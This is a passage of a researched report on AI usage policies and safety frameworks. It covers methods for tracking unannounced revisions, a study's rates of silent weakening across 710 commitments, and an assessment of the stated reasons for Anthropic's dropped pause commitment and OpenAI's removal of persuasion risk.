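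A more recent comparison covers fewer companies. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, collected the terms of five developers in November 2025 and sorted them into 15 categories. These are seven of the categories on which the developers differed:

| Prohibited use | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
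| Spreading misinformation | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Undermining democratic processes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Criminal justice, censorship and surveillance | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Fraud and predatory practices | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful content, such as bullying or promoting suicide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |

Anthropic has a "yes" in all 15 categories, while xAI has one in only seven. The gap is partly due to the method, because Davidson and colleagues began with Anthropic's terms, which were the longest, and took their categories from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that organised its rules differently would be more likely to have blanks.

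The paper's discussion contradicts some of the blanks in its table. According to the discussion, all five developers had some language about fraud, deception or scams, but the table has no entry for DeepSeek under fraud. The discussion also mentions a Google rule against tracking people without their consent, which the table does not show under surveillance. A blank may mean only that a rule was too brief to count.

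xAI's terms also show how little a rule may tell readers about what happens in practice. In January 2026, users were generating sexualised images of women and children with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Davidson and colleagues found that xAI's rules on child safety already prohibited such images of children. The terms did not specifically mention sexual images of adults made without their consent, but neither did Anthropic's or DeepSeek's.

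Klyman found no ban on political uses in Google's policies in 2024, but Davidson and colleagues recorded one in 2025. Google may have added a rule in the meantime, or the two studies may have used different categories, since a ban on undermining democracy is not the same as a ban on campaigning. Settling the question would require comparing Google's policies from the two dates.

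## Measuring what changes between versions

A researcher comparing Google's 2024 and 2025 policies first needs a copy of each. Companies often put a new policy at the same web address as the old one, so the old text can be hard to find a year later.

### Building a version history

The easiest place to start is the company's own records. Anthropic (2026) has a web page for its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that links to earlier versions and gives dated notes on the revisions. Some of the notes are very precise. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic explained that it had amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders. For some revisions it also publishes a *redline*, a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked. It published none for version 3.0 of February 2026, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite.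 The policy itself contains a changelog, a list of what changed in each version, which goes back to 2023 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Researchers who can't get old versions from the company usually turn to the Internet Archive, whose copies of web pages go back to 1996. The closest precedent for research on AI companies' documents is *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), for which Amos, Acar and colleagues collected 1,071,488 privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites. The sites had all ranked among the 100,000 most popular at some point between 2009 and 2019. For each half-year, their software opened the archived homepage closest to the middle of the period, looked for a link with words such as "privacy policy", and downloaded the linked page. Some links led to other kinds of page, so the researchers trained a classifier to remove those. About 98%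 of the documents it kept were privacy policies, and it kept 93% of the genuine ones.

Two copies a year are enough to follow long trends, but a sentence that a company adds in May and deletes in August could appear in neither. The archive also has gaps. *More Data Types More Problems* (2023), a later study of the same collection, reports an average of 8.4 copies per website, or about four years' worth.

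Amos and colleagues found that the European Union's data protection law prompted the most widespread changes of the decade. When thousands of companies rewrite their policies at about the same time, a new law is a much more likely cause than any one company's plans. The dates in a version history can therefore help explain a change.

Other organisations save new versions as they appear. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 providers of generative AI twice a day since November 2025, often enough to date an edit to within a day. Its earlier collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, covered 48 services from September 2023 to December 2025.

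The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which monitors AI companies' safety policies. Its staff log changes to the policies, including unannounced ones, and look for violations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the failures they have found into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. Only changes to the rules show up in a version history. Gallagher's main example is Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in version 3.0. A log like this is a good source of leads, but it can't show how common unannounced changes are without a count of the changes that companies announced properly.

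A company can also replace a file without changing its name or version number. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked such cases by storing each file's *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so two files with the same label but different hashes cannot be identical.

Zhu examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found nine files that a company had replaced without changing the label. Eight of the replacements were harmless. Google DeepMind had corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and OpenAI had changed some dashes. But in March 2025 Meta changed two commitments in its framework and still called it version 1.1. It deleted a few words, including "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only match the capabilities of the leading ones. It also changed the condition for withholding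 a model from a risk of "a catastrophic outcome" to a risk of "a threat scenario".

### Why comparing the texts is not enough

Ordinary software can mark every difference between two versions, but it marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise. Anthropic's redline for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 contains 15 marked passages. Zhu judged six of them to be editorial, such as the new date and version number, while the other nine made up five changes to commitments. The redline does not distinguish between the two kinds. For two of the five changes, Anthropic did not state whether they made the policy stricter or looser.

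The problem gets worse when a company rewrites its principles, because comparison software marks almost everything as changed, including promises that were only reworded. It also shows a rule that moved to another section as one deletion and one insertion.

Comparing two versions also can't show whether a missing commitment was removed or moved to another document. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to develop plans for auditing its security programme, but version 3.0 does not. A related commitment to regular testing and independent review appears in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Zhu first recorded this as a removal and corrected it to a relocation only after rechecking the coding. Such cases may be common. Amos and colleagues found that more than 20% of websites had a privacy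 policy that linked to at least one other.

One solution is to let software find the changes and people interpret them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) did this for 48 AI companies' policies on reporting security flaws. A script picked out the sections that had changed between archived versions, and the researchers then classified 205 changes that concerned AI. For two companies whose old pages were missing, they relied on public announcements, so they could date the changes only approximately.

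### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu also examined whether the companies told readers about their changes. The study covers every public version of the twelve companies' safety frameworks that Zhu could retrieve, and what each company published about its revisions. Seven of the companies had issued more than one version. Zhu traced the commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver.

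This study defines a commitment as any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we may consider" counts as well as "we must". A description of what the company already does counts as the strongest kind of commitment. Zhu recorded 710 commitments and classified each as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, as 54 did.

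Rewording alone does not count as a change. Zhu treats a change as *material* only if it affects at least one of six dimensions of the commitment:

| Dimension | Example of a material change |
|---|---|
| Scope | Meta stopped covering models that only match the leading ones |
| Threshold or trigger | Google DeepMind dropped the figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate from a danger level |
| Actor | xAI no longer committed itself to having outsiders test its safeguards |
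| Strength of obligation | Google DeepMind's safety case "will be updated" became "may be updated" |
| Scope of disclosure | A company promises a summary of its test results instead of the full results (invented example) |
| Consequence | Meta's rule for a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

Even with these definitions, small differences in wording require judgement. If a company drops an item from a list that follows "including", Zhu counts the change as material because the list defines what the rule covers. Zhu doesn't count it if the list follows "for example".

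For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision. A change is *announced* if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is a clear case because Meta listed it in its changelog.

A change is *partly announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it described this as "adjusting the update cadence", which could equally mean more frequent discussions.

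The remaining changes are *not mentioned* in the changelog. In its first framework, known as Beta, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access when it released models. Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

Zhu calculates two rates of silent change from these categories:

strict rate = (partly announced + not mentioned) ÷ all material changes

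lenient rate = not mentioned ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its revision. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate is (14 + 10) ÷ 42, or 0.57, and the lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 0.24. A single revision gives only a rough estimate, and Zhu's 95% interval for the strict rate runs from 0.42 to 0.71.

### How much the companies' accounts cover

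The same calculation for the eight revisions that came with an account gives these results:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Not mentioned | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
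| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

On the strict reading, 64% of material changes were silent, compared with 30% on the lenient reading. The gap is large because companies often describe a revision by theme. For example, a company may report that it made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without saying which requirements it changed.

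The rates depend partly on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company loosens three related promises and its changelog covers only one, the other two count as silent changes. Counting by section instead, and treating a section as announced if the company announced any change in it, lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Counting all of those as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%. On the other hand, the table also leaves out five small revisions for which Anthropic published redlines. A redline shows every change, so Zhu gives those revisions a rate of zero.

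A longer account of changes is not always more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company had loosened its commitments, but on the strict reading it did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, it never mentioned that Anthropic had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

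As Zhu expected, itemised changelogs did better than prose, with strict rates of 61% and 70%. But randomly shuffling the two labels among the eight revisions would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The strict rate tended to be lower when an account contained more separate items, but the pattern is loose. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six items in a few hundred words, yet their rates were 86% and 48%, at opposite ends of the table.

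### Weakenings and strengthenings

Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The figure stays between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu leaves out. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a similar judgement by reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index, who concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger levels.

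The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that three quarters of all the companies' changes weakened their frameworks. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall to about 48%. That would be too generous, because a new commitment might say only that the company "may" do something.

Companies were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Removals were silent in 74% of cases. The full breakdown for the eight revisions with an account is:

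| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

Weakenings and strengthenings differ almost entirely in how often companies announced them only partly. Companies failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be chance. But they were more likely to describe a change vaguely, without giving its direction, when it was a weakening. Vagueness is a milder fault than not mentioning the change at all, since an alert reader at least learns where to look.

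Additions fit poorly with the idea that companies advertise whatever makes them look good. A new safety commitment should be good publicity, yet 62% of additions were silent on the strict reading. Combining additions with strengthenings gives a silent rate of 60%, which narrows the gap with weakenings from eighteen points to ten.

Google DeepMind's two revisions also account for much of the gap. The company fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. Without those two revisions, the strict rates are about 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings.

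Zhu reports a probability of about 2% that a gap as large as the original one would arise by chance. But this test treats each change as independent, and changes in the same revision usually share an author and a changelog. The consistency across revisions is probably better evidence. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were a coin toss, at least seven would come out that way about 3.5% of the time. But the margin is tiny in some of the seven, and OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings.

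### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model first coded the rows using Zhu's codebook. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. The same model then coded all the rows three more times without seeing the earlier answers. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes, and had fresh copies of the model code those rows again.

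These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from "not mentioned" to "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% because it counts both categories as silent. The 30% figure depends heavily on how specific a changelog line has to be to count as a mention.

As a final check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its outcome, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.92. Alpha was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, partly announced it or not mentioned it, which is below the 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff set as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, the same distinction on which weakenings and strengthenings differ.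 The overall rates were less sensitive to the choice of coder. The strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55% under the two models' codes, against 58% under Zhu's.

Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disagreements, although the corrections mostly made the companies look more open. The other coders were versions of Anthropic's model, which may share the same misreadings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated people would be. Anthropic's own two revisions also supply 165 of the 392 changes. This need not have biased the coding, but more human coders or another company's model would be a useful check.

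It is also unclear whether 64% is high, since nobody has calculated the same rate for banks' codes of conduct or drug companies' safety procedures. The nearest comparison is Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026), which looked at 14 policy updates at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly from late 2025. In seven, the platform gave notice only in the policy itself or gave none. For example, YouTube removed colloidal silver, which some people sell as a remedy, from its list of harmful substances without telling users beforehand. But the researchers picked examples to illustrate different kinds of notice, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often platforms stay silent.

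### Two explanations from the study of organisations

Zhu considers two theories of why companies give incomplete accounts of their own revisions. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after lift-off. Vaughan described *structural secrecy*, in which specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing how far the whole has departed from its own rules, even when nobody is hiding anything.

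At an AI company, security engineers might rewrite their chapter of the safety framework while lawyers soften verbs in several others. Whoever writes the changelog might then summarize the revision by theme, as the policy team understood it, without ever learning of some changes. This would explain why the companies only partly announced a third of all material changes. If so, an unannounced change isn't even good evidence that the writer knowingly left it out of the changelog.

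The second theory is *decoupling*. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often separate the formal structure they display to outsiders from what they do. Nils Brunsson developed a related idea in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). On this theory, an organisation that uses its safety framework partly for display is likely to describe new commitments prominently and say less about those it has loosened.

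Decoupling gives companies a reason to overlook weakenings more often than strengthenings, but structural secrecy does not. Zhu therefore concludes that the accounts' vagueness fits structural secrecy and that the difference between 70% and 52% fits decoupling.

Zhu still declines to infer intent. The people who write changelogs may give new measures more space because they worked on them and are enthusiastic about them. They may also write with the new document open, where deleted promises no longer appear. Either habit would produce the same pattern without anyone wanting to mislead readers.

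A single silent weakening is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted to hide it. Companies have little reason to hide a strengthening, yet 52% of strengthenings were silent on the strict reading. Suppose an innocent company omits weakenings equally often, and a company that wants to hide a weakening always omits it. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.52, or about 1.9, which raises a prior probability of 0.2 to about 0.32. On the lenient reading, the ratio is about 3.4 and the probability rises to 0.46. Both probabilities may be too high, because an innocent company may overlook weakenings more often than strengthenings.

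Even a convincing explanation of why a company left a change out of its changelog would not show why it changed the framework or what it plans to do next. A company can also announce a change in full and still intend to use the freedom the change gives it.

### A record that keeps the old wording

Zhu argues that companies should have to list each material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. Anthropic does something similar for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals it has published since version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the old wording, target date and outcome of each goal the company has completed, changed or retired. The roadmap itself (Anthropic, 2026) lists twelve updates between April and October 2026, one of which corrects a mistyped date.

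The archive makes a missed deadline easy to follow. In April, Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of a project on extreme security measures by May 15. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to September 30, saying it wanted to spend the resources on more general security improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal but had not concentrated on the physical security controls in the original plan.

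Keeping the old wording also lets readers disagree with the company about what a change means. In February, one of Anthropic's goals was to update the public version of Claude's constitution, which specifies how its models should behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the updated constitution, and called the change a clarification. By Zhu's criteria it looks more like a change of trigger, and probably a weakening, because a company can revise such a document internally long before it deploys a model trained on it.

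Anthropic retired the whole goal in October. It explained that it had stopped routinely running a special check on its training data because the check had found nothing that other reviews had missed, and that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. The archive also contains promises that Anthropic didn't discuss separately in its explanation, such as one to assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public. Further down the roadmap, Anthropic still lists systematic alignment audits among the measures it expects to have in place by the time AI can fully automate the work of large research teams, possibly in early 2027. At least on that page, Anthropic has turned a firm promise into an expectation, though a reader who compared only the lists of goals might call the change a removal.

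Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't see changes to those parts. It has been less open with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the changelog described four versions but that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website where it publishes the document, so readers couldn't check the changes the company described.

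## The reasons companies and drafters give

A version history shows what a company changed but seldom why. The people who made the change can explain it, and a reader can treat their explanation like a witness's testimony, because they know more about the decision than anyone else but often have a stake in how it looks.

A stated reason is better evidence if the speaker gave it at the time, rather than only after somebody complained, and if they took part in the decision, since a spokesperson may only be repeating what colleagues said. The reason should also explain the particular change better than other explanations do. "We needed flexibility" would explain almost any weakening of any policy, so it's poor evidence of why a company made a particular change.

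### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-documented case is Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

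Anthropic described the change in the new policy's introduction and published an argument for it the same day, so readers don't have to infer from the omission that the change was deliberate.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had defined the safeguards for the nearer capability thresholds in detail, and it activated one set in May 2025. It had left the safeguards for later thresholds largely undefined, hoping that governments would be helping by the time they were needed.

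Anthropic says that three things went wrong. First, it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest level of security it defines for AI models as "currently not possible".

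Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put this more bluntly. He told Time magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Duffy and Eadicicco reported for CNN in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

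Duffy and Eadicicco also wrote that, according to Anthropic's announcement, the old policy could hinder the company's ability to compete in a growing market. The announcement doesn't contain that reason. A reader who saw only the news story would think that Anthropic had admitted to a commercial motive, so stated reasons, like missing rules, are worth checking in the original.

### The drafter's account

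The most useful testimony is Holden Karnofsky's long personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. The post is therefore a participant's account, and it was published on the day the new version was released.

Karnofsky's main complaint is that the old policy had begun to distort the company's work. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next important thresholds within two years, and the old policy seemed to require security that could resist state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect.

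Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls. Admitting to this pressure makes his account more believable, because someone inventing a flattering reason for the change would be unlikely to mention it.

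The post also explains why Anthropic didn't choose a less drastic option. METR's original 2023 proposal suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue developing if its rivals' progress was too dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic could have kept its old commitments until it needed such a clause.

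Karnofsky gives two reasons for not waiting. Staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one based on achievable goals and the other on whatever would make the risk very low. Invoking the clause would probably have alarmed nobody and taught other companies that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

This is better evidence than a general appeal to flexibility because it explains why Anthropic rewrote the policy and why it did so before reaching the thresholds. But a critic who thinks Anthropic dropped the promise because keeping it would soon hurt the company would expect the same timing. On both accounts, Anthropic didn't want to be obliged to pause, but they differ on whether it was mainly worried about the world or about its own position.

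Karnofsky's reasons also differ slightly from the company's. Anthropic lists the political climate among its three problems, whereas Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already known and the revision was "first and foremost" meant to fix design flaws. The two accounts are compatible, but the difference in emphasis suggests that Karnofsky was not just repeating an agreed line.

Karnofsky can't speak for everyone whose agreement mattered. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Karnofsky advised the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board members may have been persuaded by the reasons he gives, by worries about revenue or by both, and readers couldn't necessarily tell which from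 a drafter's post.

Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest, because he is married to Anthropic's president. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money the couple stood to make. The conflict is a good reason to be more careful with Karnofsky's account of motives, but it matters less for facts that colleagues could contradict, such as when the work began.

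### What the old policy had promised

Karnofsky's account is weakest on what the earlier text meant. He argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy had always included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But he also writes that it was "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and he holds the company responsible for that impression.

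If the promise was only an impression, version 3.0 looks more like a clarification than a removal. One LessWrong commenter rejected this, reporting that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but few specified who had promised what to whom.

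The written record is more reliable here than people's memories of conversations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, states that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 says that the previous policy "committed" Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic's own description therefore supports the critics on this point.

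A company can make a promise and still reserve the right to revise it. All twelve companies with safety frameworks reserve that right, and if doing so made every revision a clarification, no revision could count as removing a commitment.

### Whether the Pentagon's ultimatum was the cause

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company give the military unfettered access to its model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

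Several journalists connected the two events. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* called the Pentagon's campaign "the elephant in the room" because neither Anthropic's announcement nor the article in Time mentioned it. This is a poor argument from silence. Anthropic would have had good reason not to mention the dispute if it had influenced the policy, and no need to bring it up in an announcement about something else if it had not. The silence is about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

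The company's denial is hardly more informative, because a company that had given in to pressure would probably deny it too. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* reports that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the change had nothing to do with its negotiations with the Pentagon, and an unnamed source told CNN the same.

The dates are more helpful:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
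| February 2025 | Karnofsky begins to push for the rewrite |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic whether Claude could launch missiles autonomously to shoot down other missiles |
| February 15, 2026 | Axios reports that the Pentagon is threatening to cut Anthropic off |
| February 19, 2026 | Anthropic sets a goal for the new Frontier Safety Roadmap that version 3.0 requires |
| February 24, 2026 | Hegseth issues the ultimatum and Anthropic publishes version 3.0 |

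The rewrite was already a year old, so the ultimatum can't have started it. It is also hard to see how the ultimatum could have shaped the text. Version 3.0 is 19 pages long, and Anthropic released it with a roadmap and a first report on its models' risks, which is too much to write in an afternoon. The short gap between the two events, which journalists found suspicious, makes it less likely that one caused the other.

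But these dates come from people with an interest in them. Karnofsky is the only source for February 2025, and February 19 comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company's archive of its past goals. The post mentions that people commented on previews of the policy and related material. Some of them could presumably say when they saw a draft and whether it already lacked the pause commitment, which would be stronger evidence than another denial.

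The dates also don't rule out earlier pressure. Four days before Anthropic set the goal in its roadmap, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was insisting that AI companies accept "all lawful purposes" as the standard for military use. The dispute could have affected when Anthropic published the policy, or made hesitant board members more willing to approve it, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

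The content of the change fits the theory badly. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. The pause commitment concerned whether Anthropic would train and release dangerous models, so removing it did not give the Pentagon what it was asking for. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use, which were the subject of the dispute. Gizmodo found it hard not to connect the two events, but accepted that Anthropic might always have planned to make the change that week.

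### Whether the motive was commercial

A commercial motive is more plausible. Engadget noted that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and suggested that its ethics might be becoming less clear-cut as its value rose. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as part of a trend of companies weakening their commitments as the incentive to make money grows.

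Anthropic's stated reason is hard to tell apart from a commercial one. A company that believes pausing alone would make the world less safe will drop its promise to pause, and so will one that fears losing customers. To distinguish the two motives, a reader has to look for parts of the new policy where they should lead to different wording.

If Anthropic objected only to pausing alone and to no purpose, it should still be willing to promise a pause where one would help. In an appendix on competitors, it makes that promise for two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. A company that cared only about revenue would have had less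 reason to write this appendix.

However, the promises may never require Anthropic to give anything up. The first applies only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model, which is unlikely in a close race, and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is good enough. The appendix is therefore only weak evidence for the stated reason.

The new publication duties are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic now has to issue a risk report every three to six months, which takes work and may produce embarrassing findings. But a report needs outside review only if it covers a model above a very high capability threshold and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. Karnofsky admits that the threshold is probably higher than ideal, partly because the drafters ran short of time to refine it, a mundane reason that outsiders would probably not have guessed.

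Chris Painter, the director of METR, told Time that the emphasis on public reporting was welcome but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits gradually gets used to danger. This could happen even to a company acting in good faith. Karnofsky thinks it is fair to worry that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but argues that rigid ones have drawbacks too. The drafters may sincerely believe that a pause would be futile, yet find that easier to believe because a pause would be expensive.

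Later explanations have added little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an October exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic. Calvin had listed version 3.0 among Anthropic actions that seemed at odds with the company's stated concern for safety. Amodei, replying eight months after the change, defended it as necessary for flexibility but gave no new detail about the decision.

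Amodei listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as its strict filters on biological questions, and observed that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of those too. If critics can explain both strict and lax decisions by self-interest, that explanation doesn't help them tell which motive was behind this one.

All these explanations mainly concern the pause. A good reason for that change, the largest in version 3.0, does not explain the others, and Zhu found that Anthropic's account left most of the material changes unclear.

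Karnofsky's post reveals something about Anthropic's plans that the text alone could not. Karnofsky predicts that no leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, but denies that Anthropic intends to go ahead regardless of risk and says that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances. In November 2026, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, so dropping the promise did not mean that it would never hold a model back.

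### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI gave a much shorter explanation when it removed persuasion from the second version of its safety framework in April 2025. The first version tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe or do. OpenAI graded its models on each and promised not to release one that still scored above "medium" after safeguards.

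OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion outside the framework. It pointed to the Model Spec, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of people who misuse those products for influence operations. It gave this reason at the time, as a company rather than through a named drafter.

The reply amounts to a claim that OpenAI had moved the commitment elsewhere, and outsiders can check that claim. OpenAI's usage policy does ban political uses, but it already did when Klyman compared developers' rules in April 2024, a year before the change. So at least one of the safeguards OpenAI pointed to was in place before it removed this one.

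The usage policy binds customers, whereas the persuasion category could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. A ban on campaigning doesn't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is, or to withhold the model if the result is alarming. OpenAI removed its commitment to do those things, even though it still addresses the topic elsewhere.

OpenAI's new criteria explain the omission of persuasion better than its reply about usage terms does. The revised framework tracks a risk only if, among other things, the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion doesn't fit these criteria well, because influence campaigns usually work gradually and a company can close the accounts behind them.

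A less flattering explanation is that removing the persuasion category took away an obstacle OpenAI might soon have run into, much as Anthropic's rewrite did. OpenAI had rated several models "medium" on persuasion, including o1, its first reasoning model, and the next grade up would have blocked a release. The two explanations could both be true, and OpenAI's statement doesn't help to choose between them. A named drafter could at least say whether the criteria came first or whether somebody wrote them with persuasion in mind.

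### OpenAI's mission statement

No drafter appears to have published an explanation comparable to Karnofsky's for why OpenAI's mission statement no longer includes "safely". The tax form has no space for explaining why a mission has changed, so the only evidence is the sequence of filings.

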